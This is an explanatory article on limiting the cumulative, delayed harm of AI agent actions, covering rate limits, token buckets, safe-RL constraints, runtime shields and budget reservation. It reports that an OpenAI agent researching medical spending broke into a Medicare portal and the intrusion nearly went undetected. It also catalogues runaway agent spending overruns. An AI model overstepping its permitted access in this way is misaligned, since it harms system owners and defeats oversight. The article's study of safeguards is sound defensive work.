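# Limiting the cumulative harm of AI agent actions whose effects appear only later

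## How harm builds up while every action passes its check

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts on things outside itself, such as by sending messages, running programs, placing orders or steering machines. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* that an agent's intermediate steps can affect the real world, as well as its final answer. Operators therefore often check an agent's actions before it takes them. A typical check tests one action at a time, for example whether a payment is under the ceiling or a batch is small enough.

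Checking each action separately works badly when harm adds up over many actions. One discharge into a river does little harm, and so does one batch of unwanted email. If the effects also arrive late, the agent can act many more times before the first effect appears, and each new action will look as harmless as the one before. Limiting cumulative harm therefore means limiting the total, including the part that nobody can see yet. The methods come largely from control theory, which has dealt with delays for decades, and from safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards while respecting a safety constraint.

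### An invented example

Take an agent that sends marketing emails for a company, one batch a day. The example is invented, with numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Some recipients complain to the mail provider. Complaints about a batch start three days after it goes out and then fade, and the provider blocks the company when its complaint load passes 10. The load on day t follows

x(t) = 0.8 x(t−1) + u(t−3)

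where u(t) is the size of the batch that the agent sends on day t, in units that each add 1 to the load when their complaints begin.

In general terms, the load, x, is the accumulated quantity that causes harm when it exceeds the harm threshold, L, which is 10 here. The effect delay, here three days, is the time between an action and the first appearance of its effect. The carry-over factor, ρ, is the share of the load that remains from one period to the next. Here it is 0.8, so a fifth of the load disappears each day. Pending effects are the effects that past actions have yet to produce.

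Each day the agent reads x(t) and then chooses u(t). It follows a cautious-sounding rule of sending 10 minus today's load, or nothing if the load is 10 or more.

| Day | Load the agent reads | Batch it sends | Units pending after sending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| 4 | 18 | 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 24.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 19.5 | 0 | 0 |
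| 7 | 15.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 12.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 9.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

An auditor reading the log would find no fault with any batch, because each was no larger than the gap between that day's load and the threshold. The agent stops sending on day 3, but by then it can no longer prevent the load from passing the threshold on day 4 and peaking on day 5 at 24.4, nearly two and a half times the permitted level.

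The load exceeds the threshold only because of the delay. If complaints began the day after sending, the same rule would produce loads of 10, 8, 8.4 and 8.32 and settle at 8.33, always within the threshold. With a three-day delay, the rule has the same resting point, but the agent keeps overshooting it. If the provider only issued a warning and let the company carry on, the load would pass 10 again on day 15 and reach 13.2 on day 16. *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (Alves Neto, 2026) recounts a familiar result from control theory, that even a small delay can destabilise a system that was stable without it. Language-model agents over-order in much the same way when they manage stock.

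On days 1 and 2, the agent went wrong by treating today's load as a full description of its situation. The load is zero on days 0, 1 and 2, but the effects already pending before the agent sends anything are 0, 10 and 20 units. Most reinforcement learning assumes the Markov property, which holds when the current state and action contain everything that bears on what happens next, and a delay breaks this assumption. The standard fix in Alves Neto's survey is to add past observations and actions to the state. In the email example, the state needs only today's load and the sizes of the previous two days' batches. That adds just two numbers, but a long delay adds more, and an agent that has to learn from the larger state learns more slowly.

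### Three kinds of limit

A rate limit is a maximum amount of action per period, set in advance. A suitable limit for the email agent is 2 units a day. With a carry-over factor of 0.8, a constant daily batch u pushes the load towards u/(1 − 0.8), or 5u, so 2 units a day bring the load ever closer to 10 without passing it. Enforcing the limit doesn't require measuring the load, but choosing it requires the right carry-over factor. If the factor were 0.9, 2 units a day would push the load towards 20.

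An action budget is a maximum total amount of action, which the operator may or may not replenish. A budget of 10 units that is never replenished would keep the email agent within its threshold however it timed its batches, but once the agent had used all 10 it could never act again, even after the load had faded to nothing. Refilling the budget with 10 units each week would let the agent keep working, but would no longer guarantee that the load stays within the threshold. For example, using 10 units on day 0 and another 10 on day 7 would put the load at 12.1 on day 10. Writing on AI agents usually uses the word "budget" differently. Qi and colleagues use it for limits on tokens (the fragments of text a language model processes), waiting time, money or energy, and an agent can stay within all of these while the load climbs.

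A model-based cap limits the size of the next action based on a prediction of the load. On day 1 of the example, the model would predict that today's batch will begin to draw complaints on day 4, when the 10 units sent on day 0 will have faded to 8. That leaves room for 2 units today, where the naive rule allowed 10. Unlike a fixed rate limit, this cap can let the agent send more when the load is low, but any errors in the model carry over to the cap.

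### How much of the load anyone can see

The email agent has an easy version of the problem because it can see the delayed effect. It reads the load exactly and knows what it has sent, so if the equation is right, it can calculate the next two days' loads before it decides anything.

Now suppose the provider reports complaints from only a sample of recipients. The effect is then visible only with error, so a reading of 7 may stand for a true load of 5 or 11. The load becomes a hidden state, a quantity that the agent and its overseer cannot observe directly and must infer. Alves Neto treats delayed feedback as partial observability too, but delay and error need different remedies. A record of past batches fully makes up for a known delay, but no record makes up for a noisy complaint count, so whoever sets the limit has to work with a belief, which is a probability distribution over possible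 loads given past actions and observations.

In the hardest case, the effect is never observed. For example, the provider might publish nothing, so the company learns of the problem only when the block happens. Any limit then has to be based on the record of what the agent sent and on assumptions about what each batch does, and the company has no readings with which to correct a wrong assumption.

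Immediate harm can also go unnoticed. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurer, and that OpenAI's security team documented the incident only in a retrospective review, by 12 August. The agency that runs the portal learned of the breach on 10 September through an email from OpenAI. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might otherwise have gone undiscovered.

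### Why a bound on the average does not hold the threshold

Safe reinforcement learning has a standard way of limiting a total. Every step of a run carries a cost, and the agent maximises its reward subject to

E[ c(0) + c(1) + … + c(T−1) ] ≤ B

where c(t) is the cost at step t, T the number of steps, B the budget, and E the expected value, that is, the average over all the runs the agent might have. The framework is called a constrained Markov decision process. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular formulations, and explain its popularity by convenience: the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can fold the two into one weighted sum.

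The E in the constraint is an expectation, so the constraint limits only the average over many runs. Suppose it counts the days on which the email agent's load is above 10 and allows an average of half a day per ten-day run. The naive rule produces five such days, days 4 to 8. An agent that follows the naive rule in one run out of ten, and sends a harmless 2 units a day in the other nine, averages exactly half a day. It satisfies the constraint even though the provider blocks the company in one run out of ten.

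In safe reinforcement learning, *Safe Score Matching* (2026) notes that even an optimal solution can satisfy the constraint while individual runs break the limit, because the constraint aggregates over starting conditions and runs. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, adds that the violations may come in short bursts, which matters where a single unsafe manoeuvre causes the failure. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees with high probability that the expected cost stays within its bound in every training episode. That probability covers chance in the learning process, so the guarantee does not ensure that the next run will stay under the limit.

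For the email agent, a hard threshold would instead require x(t) ≤ 10 on every day of every run, that is, with probability 1. Wachi and colleagues describe several constraints of this "almost sure" type and note that they usually lower the reward. An agent that must never breach the threshold has to hold back even when a breach is unlikely.

The chance constraint falls between the average and the hard threshold. It limits the probability of any breach during a run to at most δ. An expected-cost constraint can guarantee this if the designer chooses the costs carefully. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assigns a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1) to each unsafe step and −δ/(T+1) to each safe step, over a run of T+1 steps. The total cost is then the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the average total is zero or less, the average number of unsafe steps is at most δ. The probability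 of having any unsafe step cannot exceed that average number, so the chance constraint holds.

The argument is exact only if costs late in a run count as much as early ones. Reinforcement learning commonly discounts later costs, and the breach probability can then exceed δ by a small amount that grows with the length of the run. The condition is also stricter than necessary. A naive run of the email agent has five days over the threshold, so an average limit of 0.01 such days still allows one naive run in 500, whereas a chance constraint with δ = 0.01 would allow one in 100.

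A cumulative budget can be enforced in each run by tracking how much of it remains. Wachi and colleagues state that, if costs are never negative, the total stays within the budget exactly when each step's cost is no larger than the budget remaining at that step. Tomashevskiy uses this idea to build a shield, a component outside the agent that blocks proposed actions it cannot show to be safe enough. The shield divides the remaining budget by the number of steps left, lowers the resulting threshold in dense or fast-changing traffic, and replaces any action whose cost exceeds it. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.0822 for a driving policy without the shield and 0.0069 for the same policy with it. This comparison shows the value of having a shield more than the value of deriving its threshold from a budget. The formal guarantee also covers only the cost, a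 measure of closeness to other vehicles, and it assumes that the cost estimate is accurate and that an acceptable alternative action always exists.

Unlike the email agent, the driving shield can estimate how close a manoeuvre will bring the car to its neighbours before the car moves, so it can deduct the manoeuvre's effect from its budget immediately. The email agent's rule, "Send 10 minus today's load", is also a remaining-budget test, but the effect of each batch is deducted three days late. By the time the first batch is deducted, the test has already approved 30 units against a limit of 10.

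## Measuring what accumulates, how late it appears and how long it lasts

In the email example, the threshold of 10, the three-day delay and the carry-over factor of 0.8 were given. An operator with a real agent must first decide which quantity these numbers describe, and then find them.

### Choosing the load and counting who adds to it

The load should be whatever the harm threshold applies to. The mail provider blocks the company over complaints, so the operator can use the number of emails sent as the load only if it also knows how many complaints each email draws. The provider's rule also determines how long past complaints count. If complaints stay on the company's record permanently, the carry-over factor is 1. If the provider looks only at the last 20 days, the load is a moving count that drops each complaint on its 21st day. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian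 Safety Constraints* (Low and Kumar, 2024) sets similar moving-window limits for simulated robots. One robot could spend at most 15% of the last 20 time steps outside a safe zone.

The operator then has to list everyone whose actions add to the load. The provider counts complaints against the company, whichever agent sent the email. If two agents each keep to 2 units a day, the load climbs towards 20, so a limit has to cover both of them together. Some influences are outside anyone's control. *On the Challenges of using Reinforcement Learning in Precision Drug Dosing* (Basu, Legault and colleagues, 2023) lists meals and the sugar that a fasting body makes among the things an insulin-dosing agent does not observe. An operator has to measure such influences or leave a margin for them.

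### Estimating the response curve

The response curve shows how much one unit of action adds to the load at each later time. For the email agent, it is 0 on the day of sending and the next two days, then 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. These values add up to 5, so 2 units a day push the load towards 10.

The most direct way to find the curve is a single test action. The operator waits for a quiet spell, sends one unit and reads the load every day. If the readings stop on day 2, the unit appears to have no effect. If they stop on day 7, they add up to 3.36, which suggests that 2.97 units a day are safe, but that rate would push the load to 14.9. To capture 95% of the total, the operator has to keep reading until day 16. An operator who assumes a constant carry-over factor can stop much sooner, because two successive readings of 1 and 0.8 are enough to calculate it. However, this shortcut misses any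 small part of the effect that fades more slowly than the rest.

Late readings can distort the curve too. *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* (2026) notes that a glucose sensor's readings lag behind blood glucose. If the mail provider published its complaint counts two days late, a test would show complaints starting on day 5, even though the load began to rise on day 3.

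Other causes acting during the test are harder to remove. Namazi and Shakeri (2026), in *From Prediction to Practice*, avoided them by simulating diabetes patients. They ran each episode with different insulin plans but kept the patient, history and later meals the same, so any difference between runs came from the insulin. They followed each run for four hours to cover delayed and sustained effects. A company can't both send and withhold the same batch, so it has to repeat the test on randomly chosen days or withhold the batch from a random group of recipients for comparison.

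A small test can also mislead about large actions. Suppose a batch of size u added u + 0.1u² to the load instead of u. A test with 1 unit would add 1.1, so scaling up would predict 11 for a batch of 10, but that batch would add 20. The safest course is to permit no action larger than the largest one tested. It also helps to test two batches close together, because effects that add up when the batches are far apart may not do so when they overlap.

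Using logged data requires no extra collection and adds no new risk, but the data reflect the agent's reasons for choosing its actions. In the email agent's log, the load is 0 on the three days when it sent 10 units and averages 16.7 on the six following days, when it sent nothing. An analyst who compared same-day figures would wrongly conclude that sending email reduces complaints.

Namazi and Shakeri show the same problem with insulin. Automatic controllers deliver more insulin when glucose is high or rising, so a forecasting model trained on their records can learn that more insulin goes with more glucose. When the researchers changed the background insulin in the simulator, several models predicted the wrong direction of change in more than 90% of cases. Some models were better at predicting the direction of change after single doses, but often selected doses with a higher simulated risk.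 Accurate forecasts under the old controller are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the response curve correctly.

An analyst can still recover the correct curve from the email log by relating each day's load to the previous day's load and the batch sent three days before. In general, according to Madapathi (2026) in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, ordinary logs are enough if they record the full state, cover the relevant actions, and include everything that affects both the action and the outcome. Few operators can be sure their logs meet the last condition. Adding some random variation to the agent's actions, within safe bounds, makes the log much more informative.

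When the effect is never observed, the operator has only expert bounds to rely on. An expert might say that complaints begin two to four days after a batch and fade by 10% to 30% a day. The operator can then assume the worst curve in that range, which means permitting fewer actions. Such bounds can fail if they describe a typical case and the actual one is atypical. Basu and colleagues point out that both the delay and the duration of a drug's effect differ between individuals. Bounds can also be used to check the other methods. Even the crude statement that insulin lowers glucose would have exposed the forecasters that predicted the reverse.

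### Putting pending actions into the state

Once the operator knows the curve, the standard fix of adding a list of recent actions to the state makes a delayed system predictable again. On day 2, with two batches of 10 pending, the email agent can calculate that the load will be 10 on day 3, 0.8 × 10 + 10 = 18 on day 4, and 0.8 × 18 = 14.4 on day 5, plus the load from any batch it sends on day 2. The load on day 5 will therefore be above the threshold even if the agent sends nothing on day 2.

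*Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026) states the general result, which it credits to Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003). If an agent sees the state Δ steps late, treating the last state it saw and its Δ most recent actions as a single state restores the Markov property, and the best policy for this enlarged problem is also the best for the original one. The drawback is the size of the new state space, which contains every combination of an old state with Δ actions, as *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) explains. With eleven possible batch sizes, the email agent's two pending batches have 121 possible combinations. If complaints took two weeks to start, there would be thirteen pending batches and about 35 trillion combinations. *Mind the Execution Gap* (2026) describes two other families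 of methods. One predicts the present state with a model, and the other handles delays that vary or that the agent cannot fully observe.

The list works for the email agent because today's load already includes what remains of older batches. If the provider stops publishing the load, the agent has only the list, and a list of fixed length always leaves out part of an effect that fades gradually. At a steady 2 units a day, the true load approaches 10, but the last seven batches account for only 6.7 of it. The agent then needs a running total that keeps a share of every past action's effect.

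### The drug-dosing study

Basu and colleagues gave what they believe was the first formal treatment of prolonged action effects. Most of the earlier glucose controllers they reviewed treated the current reading as the whole state, or added only the latest dose. In their model, the next state depends on the current state and on every dose of the last κ steps, where κ is the number of steps until a dose's effect becomes negligible. They call the model a prolonged action effect partially observable Markov decision process, or PAE-POMDP.

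They then replace the list of doses with one number, the "effective action":

e(t) = ρ e(t−1) + u(t−1), with e(0) = 0

Here u is the dose and ρ is the carry-over factor (λ in the paper). With ρ = 0, past doses have no influence, and with ρ = 1, every dose acts forever. Adding the running total e(t) to the observed state restores the Markov property if each dose fades at a constant rate and the effects of separate doses add up. Clinicians keep a similar running total for insulin, called insulin on board.

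The study identifies delay as a problem but addresses only how effects persist. In the email example, the same formula accounts for both delay and persistence. By day 2 the effective action is 0.8 × 10 + 10 = 18, which equals the load that arrives on day 4. The agent can calculate this from its own log without reading the load.

The first experiment used a toy task called MoveBlock, in which an agent pushes a block across a slippery floor to a target, using as little force as possible. The agent sees the block's position but not its speed, so it can't directly observe how its earlier pushes are still moving the block. A simple learning agent that also received the effective action consistently outperformed the same agent without it.

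The second experiment used one virtual adult from a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. At each step the agent chose a whole number of insulin units from 0 to 5. The target range for blood glucose was 100 to 150 mg/dL, and an episode ended below 70 or above 200. The researchers compared four policies.

| Policy | What it knows | How it dosed over ten test episodes |
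|---|---|---|
| Fixed dose | Current glucose | More insulin at higher readings; every episode ended with glucose too low |
| DQN, a standard deep learning agent | Current glucose | A constant 1 unit, the smallest dose above zero |
| ADRQN, an agent with a recurrent network | Glucose and the last 15 doses | Sparing, but used every dose size; often overdosed around meals and ended with glucose too low |
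| Effective-DQN | Glucose and the effective action | Only 1 unit at a time, with pauses; no episode ended with glucose too low |

The fixed rule earned the lowest reward, and DQN earned only slightly more. ADRQN and Effective-DQN did about equally well, but ADRQN took 360 minutes to train for 10,000 episodes and Effective-DQN took 129. The comparison between DQN and Effective-DQN is the most informative because they share a learning method and a dose size. Effective-DQN, which also had information on how much insulin was still active, learned when to stop dosing.

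The safety result is less well supported. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that they observed avoidance of low glucose but imposed no constraint to guarantee it, and that 2-unit doses or more frequent 1-unit doses might have changed this behaviour. They also removed sensor noise and tested a single patient. They add in the appendix that, at low doses, the effect of insulin lasts longer as the dose grows, which is hard to reconcile with a constant rate of fading.

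Later work has mostly improved how the agent learns. Wang and Gu (2024), in *An Improved Strategy for Blood Glucose Control Using Multi-Step Deep Reinforcement Learning*, kept the effective action, with a carry-over factor of 0.95, and the same virtual patient, but trained the agent on rewards summed over 16 steps. Glucose stayed in range for 85.62% of the test time, which they report as 28.7% above Effective-DQN. Almost every episode still ended when a meal sent glucose too high, and a running total of insulin does not include meals. The language-model controller in *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control* receives a window of past glucose readings, insulin and meals, but the meals are included only if patients announce them.

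*Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) replaces a fixed rate of fading with weights that spread an action's effect over several future steps. Putting all the weight on one later step gives an ordinary fixed delay. *Regret-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) keeps a persistent trace of past harm as part of the state.

Namazi and Shakeri's results give some idea of how much a single running total can capture. They tested how often forecasting models warned of low glucose at least 15 minutes ahead when the episode began shortly after an insulin dose. A simple linear model, given only the latest glucose reading, its rate of change and the insulin on board, caught 82.0% and 79.7% of these episodes in two groups of patients, while the best of the more complex models caught 86.6% and 81.1%. In two groups made up entirely of children, the simple model caught 27.5% and 19.9%, and the best of the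 more complex models caught 35.4% and 27.3%. Across all the models, the average was only 49.5% for episodes that followed a dose, when pending effects matter most, compared with 67.6% for other episodes.

### Forward models learned from data

A response curve describes one action and one load. When many variables affect each other, an operator may prefer to train a forward model, which predicts the state an action will lead to over the next few steps. Madapathi's motivating case is a coding agent that makes the requested database change correctly but silently removes a rule that other services depend on.

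Madapathi's experiments used seven artificial systems, five with 10 variables and two with 20, in which each variable depends on noise and on the values of some of the others one step earlier. A planner simulated six candidate actions for three steps each, discarded those that would push a safety variable over its threshold, and took no action if none remained. Across 408 training runs, he compared a model that learns a separate mechanism for each variable with three models that have no such structure.

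The structured model predicted better in all 396 paired comparisons. Its mean squared error over three steps was 0.009 on the smaller systems and 0.032 on the larger ones, compared with 0.011 and 0.036 for the best of the other models. Safety improved less clearly. Madapathi measured violations on a scale where 0 is the score of a planner that knows the system's true equations and 1 is the score of a planner that assumes actions do nothing. The structured model scored 0.25 on the smaller systems and 0.41 on the larger ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.53 for the best alternatives, but the difference on the smaller systems was small enough to be noise. Even the planner that knew the true equations allowed violations in 3.7% to 16% of episodes, because it also started from a noisy reading.

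Even a small error of 0.009, which amounts to about 0.1 on variables that mostly lie between −1 and 1, left a quarter of the avoidable violations in place. Giving the model the true map of which variable affects which barely helped on the smaller systems. The remaining errors came from noisy training data and noisy starting readings, and the planner kept no safety margin to absorb them. When the model had to construct its own variables instead of using the observed ones, its scores worsened to 0.68 and 0.90.

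Madapathi warns that he tested no language models or text-based tasks, and that his artificial systems favoured the structured model. He also withdraws an earlier version's claim of a 36-fold safety improvement; the model in that version had learned no connections between variables. The tests are also limited as evidence about cumulative harm, because each test covered one decision over three steps. If the email agent's complaints took four days to start, a three-day simulation would predict the same load for every batch size.

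### Learning the constraint from labelled histories

Sometimes nobody can specify the load or its threshold, but a person or a program can still label a record of behaviour safe or unsafe. Low and Kumar train a recurrent neural network on such labels. The network reads a trajectory (a sequence of states and actions) one step at a time and updates a summary of the history. At each step it estimates the probability that behaviour is still safe, and the product of these estimates is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. The agent then learns to earn reward while keeping at least 90% of its trajectories safe.

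The network correctly classified 97% to 99% of trajectories under constraints such as a cap on average speed over the last 50 steps. In three of the tasks, agents that also received the history summary complied better than agents that saw only the current state. However, Low and Kumar trained the network on about 400,000 trajectories per task, labeled by a script that had access to the true constraint.

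*TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) reduced the number considerably, needing between about 2,700 and 5,800 labelled trajectories in its eight main tasks. Its method works out from accept-or-reject labels which steps contributed to a violation. In a small trial with a human labeller, 100 trajectories per training run were enough to beat two rival methods. The method assumes that a violation can never be undone, which fits a block by the mail provider. The assumption fails for a load that fades if the labeller judges only the current level, because the email agent would be in violation on day 8 and acceptable again on day 9.

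A more basic problem is that the record may be labelled before the harm appears. On the evening of day 2, the email agent has sent 30 units and its load is still 0. A labeller who judged the record then would mark it safe, and the network would learn that sending 10 units a day for three days is acceptable. The correct label isn't available until day 4, when the load passes 10. With a real provider, the company would also have to be blocked once for each "unsafe" label, and if the harm is never observed, there would be no such labels.

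## Setting and enforcing rate limits and action budgets

An operator who can't observe the load can still count the agent's actions exactly. If the operator also has a worst-case response curve, that count is enough to keep the load below its threshold.

### Deriving a limit from the worst case

If an agent takes at most r units of an action per day, each past day adds to today's load at most r times the share of its effect that is present today. The total load is then at most r × S, where S is the sum of the response curve, so the highest safe daily limit is L/S. For the email agent, S is 5 and L is 10, so the limit is 2 units a day.

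An operator who has only the expert's bounds from the email example would set the limit using the slowest fading within those bounds, 10% a day. This doubles S to 10 and halves the limit to 1 unit. The expert's range of two to four days for the delay doesn't affect the limit if every batch has the same delay. If the delay varies between batches, however, batches from three successive days can start drawing complaints on the same day, which raises the worst load from 10r to 12r and lowers the limit to 0.83 units.

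Other sources of the load count against the same allowance. In the original example, if the company's staff send up to half a unit a day, the agent can send only 1.5.

### Quotas, windows and token buckets

A fixed daily limit stops the agent from catching up after a quiet day, so operators often prefer a total over a longer period. The simplest version is a calendar quota, such as 10 units per calendar week. The email agent can send 10 units on a Sunday and another 10 on the Monday without exceeding either week's quota, which brings the load to 0.8 × 10 + 10 = 18. If the agent has also sent 10 units on every previous Sunday, the load reaches 20.1. A calendar quota can be no higher than about 4.96 units a week if it is to keep the load within 10 at all times.

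A sliding window closes this gap by limiting the total over any seven consecutive days. The worst case is then a full batch every seventh day. With a limit of 10 units, the load would climb to 12.7, so the limit must be lowered to 7.90.

A token bucket is an allowance that refills at r units a day up to a capacity of b. (These tokens are unrelated to a language model's tokens.) The agent can act only if the bucket holds enough units for the action, and any refill above b is lost. Over n consecutive days, the agent can use at most b + (n − 1)r units, which is a full bucket on the first morning plus n − 1 later refills.

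The worst load follows from this. Recent batches have faded least, so the most harmful pattern is to send r units every day for a long time, which leaves the bucket full each morning, and then to empty it in a single batch. Any other permitted pattern either sends some of these units earlier, when they have longer to fade, or doesn't send them at all. Assuming no load left over from before the limit began, the worst load is

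b + rρ + rρ² + rρ³ + … = b + rρ/(1 − ρ)

With a carry-over factor of 0.8, this is b + 4r. A bucket with r = 2 and b = 2 just meets the threshold of 10, as does one with r = 1 and b = 6. In the second case, a long run of 1 unit a day brings the load to 5, and a batch of 6 then takes it to 0.8 × 5 + 6 = 10. Setting r to 0 and b to 10 gives the action budget that the operator never replenishes.

The formula also extends to effects that build up before they fade. If the response curve rises to a single peak of G and then falls, and its values add up to S, the worst load is (b − r)G + rS. For the email agent, G is 1 and S is 5, so the worst load is again b + 4r.

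The table compares four limits that all keep the email agent's load within 10.

| Limit | Largest batch | Most in the first seven days after a quiet spell | Most per week in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.96 units per calendar week | 4.96 | 9.92, if the seven days span two calendar weeks | 4.96 |
| 7.90 units in any seven days | 7.90 | 7.90 | 7.90 |
| Bucket with r = 1, b = 6 | 6 | 12 | 7 |
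| Bucket with r = 2, b = 2 | 2 | 14 | 14 |

The calendar quota does worst in the long run because it has to be set low enough to allow for two full quotas on successive days. The choice between the sliding window and the larger bucket depends on the work. The window permits a bigger batch but then makes the agent wait a week, while the bucket lets the agent continue at 1 unit a day.

### What the delay changes and what the limit costs

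The bucket formula omits the three-day delay because a constant delay moves the whole load curve later without changing its height. The same bucket would therefore be safe if complaints took a month to begin. Longer-lasting effects, however, raise the peak considerably. If the carry-over factor were 0.9 instead of 0.8, the worst load would be b + 9r, or 20 for the smaller bucket and 15 for the larger one. An operator with limited time for testing should therefore use it to measure how long effects last. The delay still determines how long a mistake goes unnoticed, since a limit that is too high causes no visible trouble until the effects begin.

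A fixed limit prevents some useful work. After a quiet spell, an agent that knew the true load could send 10 units at once and then 2 units a day, for a total of 28 over ten days. The smaller bucket allows 20 units over the same period, and the larger one allows 15. In the long run, no limit that keeps the load within 10 can allow more than an average of 2 units a day. The smaller bucket therefore doesn't reduce the long-run volume if the work arrives steadily, whereas the larger one halves it in return for bigger batches.

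Caution about the response curve further reduces the work an agent can do. If the true carry-over factor is 0.8 but the operator has to assume 0.9, the daily limit is 1 unit and the agent does only half the work it could safely do.

### Budgets that subtract damage

When the operator can see damage, it is tempting to leave the actions alone and deduct the damage from a budget. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, define such a safety budget. At each step the environment reports damage, D, of either 0 or 1, and no run may have more than M units in total. The remaining budget, K, starts at M and follows

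K(t+1) = K(t) − D(t)

The agent must keep its remaining budget, K, at zero or above with probability 1. Adding K to the state turns this limit on a total into a simpler rule that the agent must never enter a state where K is negative.

A simple counter like this fails when the damage comes late, as the email agent's original rule did. If the agent is allowed one day with a load above 10, its budget is still 1 when day 4 begins, two days after the agent's last large batch. The load then exceeds 10 on five days, which brings the budget to −4.

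Besides counting, the method developed by Castellano and colleagues learns which combinations of state and action can lead to damage later, no matter what the agent does next, and rules them out. They prove that the expected number of trials needed to find all these combinations is finite. Their upper bound on this number grows with the number of combinations and with the lag, the longest the agent may have to wait to see the damage from an unsafe action.

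The email agent's state would have to include the pending batches, so there would be many possible states. The agent also has to cause damage to learn from it. In the paper's experiment, a simulated robot learned to avoid walls and an obstacle over two million episodes, and any collision ended the episode. A company can't let its mail provider block it as often as this kind of training would require.

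The simpler fix is to deduct the most damage an action could cause from the agent's budget when the agent takes it. If a unit of email might add 0.5 to 1.5 to the load, the operator deducts 1.5. Once all the complaints are in, the operator can return the difference between the deduction and the actual harm. Returning it sooner would bring back the original problem, because a batch can still draw complaints after three days without any.

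If nobody ever observes the harm, no measurement can justify giving back what was deducted, so the budget can recover only with time. A token bucket, for example, deducts for the whole batch at once and refills slowly enough for old effects to fade. A budget can instead deduct the harm a model predicts, but it then depends on the model being right.

### From a remaining budget to a limit on the next step

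A budget alone doesn't stop the agent from using it all at once. Dividing the remaining budget by the number of steps left, as Tomashevskiy does in the driving shield, limits how much the agent can use at each step. With 20 units for ten days, the email agent may use up to 2 units on the first day. If it uses only 1, the limit for the second day is 19/9, or about 2.11.

The budget part of the shield's threshold can't fall while every action stays within it, although Tomashevskiy describes the shield as tightening as costs accumulate. An action that uses exactly its share of the budget leaves the next share unchanged, and one that uses less makes the next share larger. The threshold tightens only if traffic conditions lower it or an action uses more than its share, for example because the car has no acceptable alternative.

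The total still stays within the budget, but the timing can be a problem when the load is delayed. An agent that sends nothing for nine days may send all 20 units on the tenth, producing a load of 20. If a new ten-day budget begins the next morning, the agent can also spend two budgets back to back, as it could at the boundary between two calendar weeks. A fixed ceiling on the daily batch prevents both problems. With a ceiling of 2 units, for example, the agent can never send more than the worst-case limit allows, however much budget it has saved.

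### How limits fail in running software

These calculations all assume that the software counts every action before it happens. The most detailed evidence on how often this fails concerns spending, which operators notice because they are billed for it. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed budget overruns by language-model agents from 2023 to 2026.

Khan selected 21 projects from among popular agent frameworks on GitHub, where developers share code. Each project offered a budget setting or had a public report of runaway spending. Khan searched their issue reports for terms such as "infinite loop" and "runaway" and found 167 candidates, 110 of which met the criteria for inclusion. Of these, 63 are overruns that users reported. Most of the other 47 are requests for a missing limit or acknowledgements by maintainers that it was missing. The largest loss was about $2,150. Another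 user lost $235 in four days to a loop in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

Retry loops are the most common cause, accounting for 27 of the 110 entries. Problems with seeing or tracking costs account for 22, prompts that kept growing for 13, and storage that multiplied costs for another 13. In 12 entries the framework had no working overall budget, and in 11 an agent had handed work to several sub-agents that together overspent. The software silently dropped settings in six entries, and images inflated the cost in the remaining six.

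This ranking is tentative. A second rater, working independently, agreed only moderately with the first on causes, with a kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A higher kappa of 0.837 is for a different set of labels, which don't directly separate the 63 overruns from the other entries. Khan also acknowledges that a search for failures can't show how common they are. In a separate sample of 20 projects chosen by popularity alone, 12 had similar reports, though only one person classified them.

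A common weakness in budget enforcement is checking the total only after an action has finished. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) propose formal limits on the tokens, calls, time and money an agent may use. The number of tokens is known only once a call to a language model ends, so their monitor can stop the next call but not the one that breaks the budget. In one trial, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens had used 56,000 by the time the monitor halted it.

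A program can enforce a spending limit by reserving the estimated cost of each call before making it. In Khan's comparison, an agent kept retrying a task under a cap of 2 cents. Five existing mechanisms, some of which counted steps and others money already spent, exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. A program that reserved an upper estimate before each call never exceeded it. The runs were almost identical because the models had their randomness turned down, so they amount to little more than one observation per mechanism. The reserving program also had no overruns in a separate test of 160 runs at various levels of randomness.

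### Reservation and settlement

A reservation is an amount that the software deducts from a budget before an action runs and corrects once the outcome is known. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies reservations to actions on outside services, where a crash can make it unclear whether an action took place. The paper describes a runtime, a layer of software between the agent and these services, that handles each action in stages.

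The runtime first determines the exact action the agent is requesting and the most budget that action could use. It then reserves that amount and records the intended action in a single database transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other. Next, it repeats the permission checks and dispatches the action. Finally, it classifies the outcome and settles the reservation.

If the system can establish that an action never started, it releases the whole reservation. If the action finished, it counts the measured use against the budget. If the action may have run but the outcome is unclear, and no better measurement exists, it counts the full reserved amount. Zhang insists that a timeout, a missing reply or a crash is never evidence that nothing happened.

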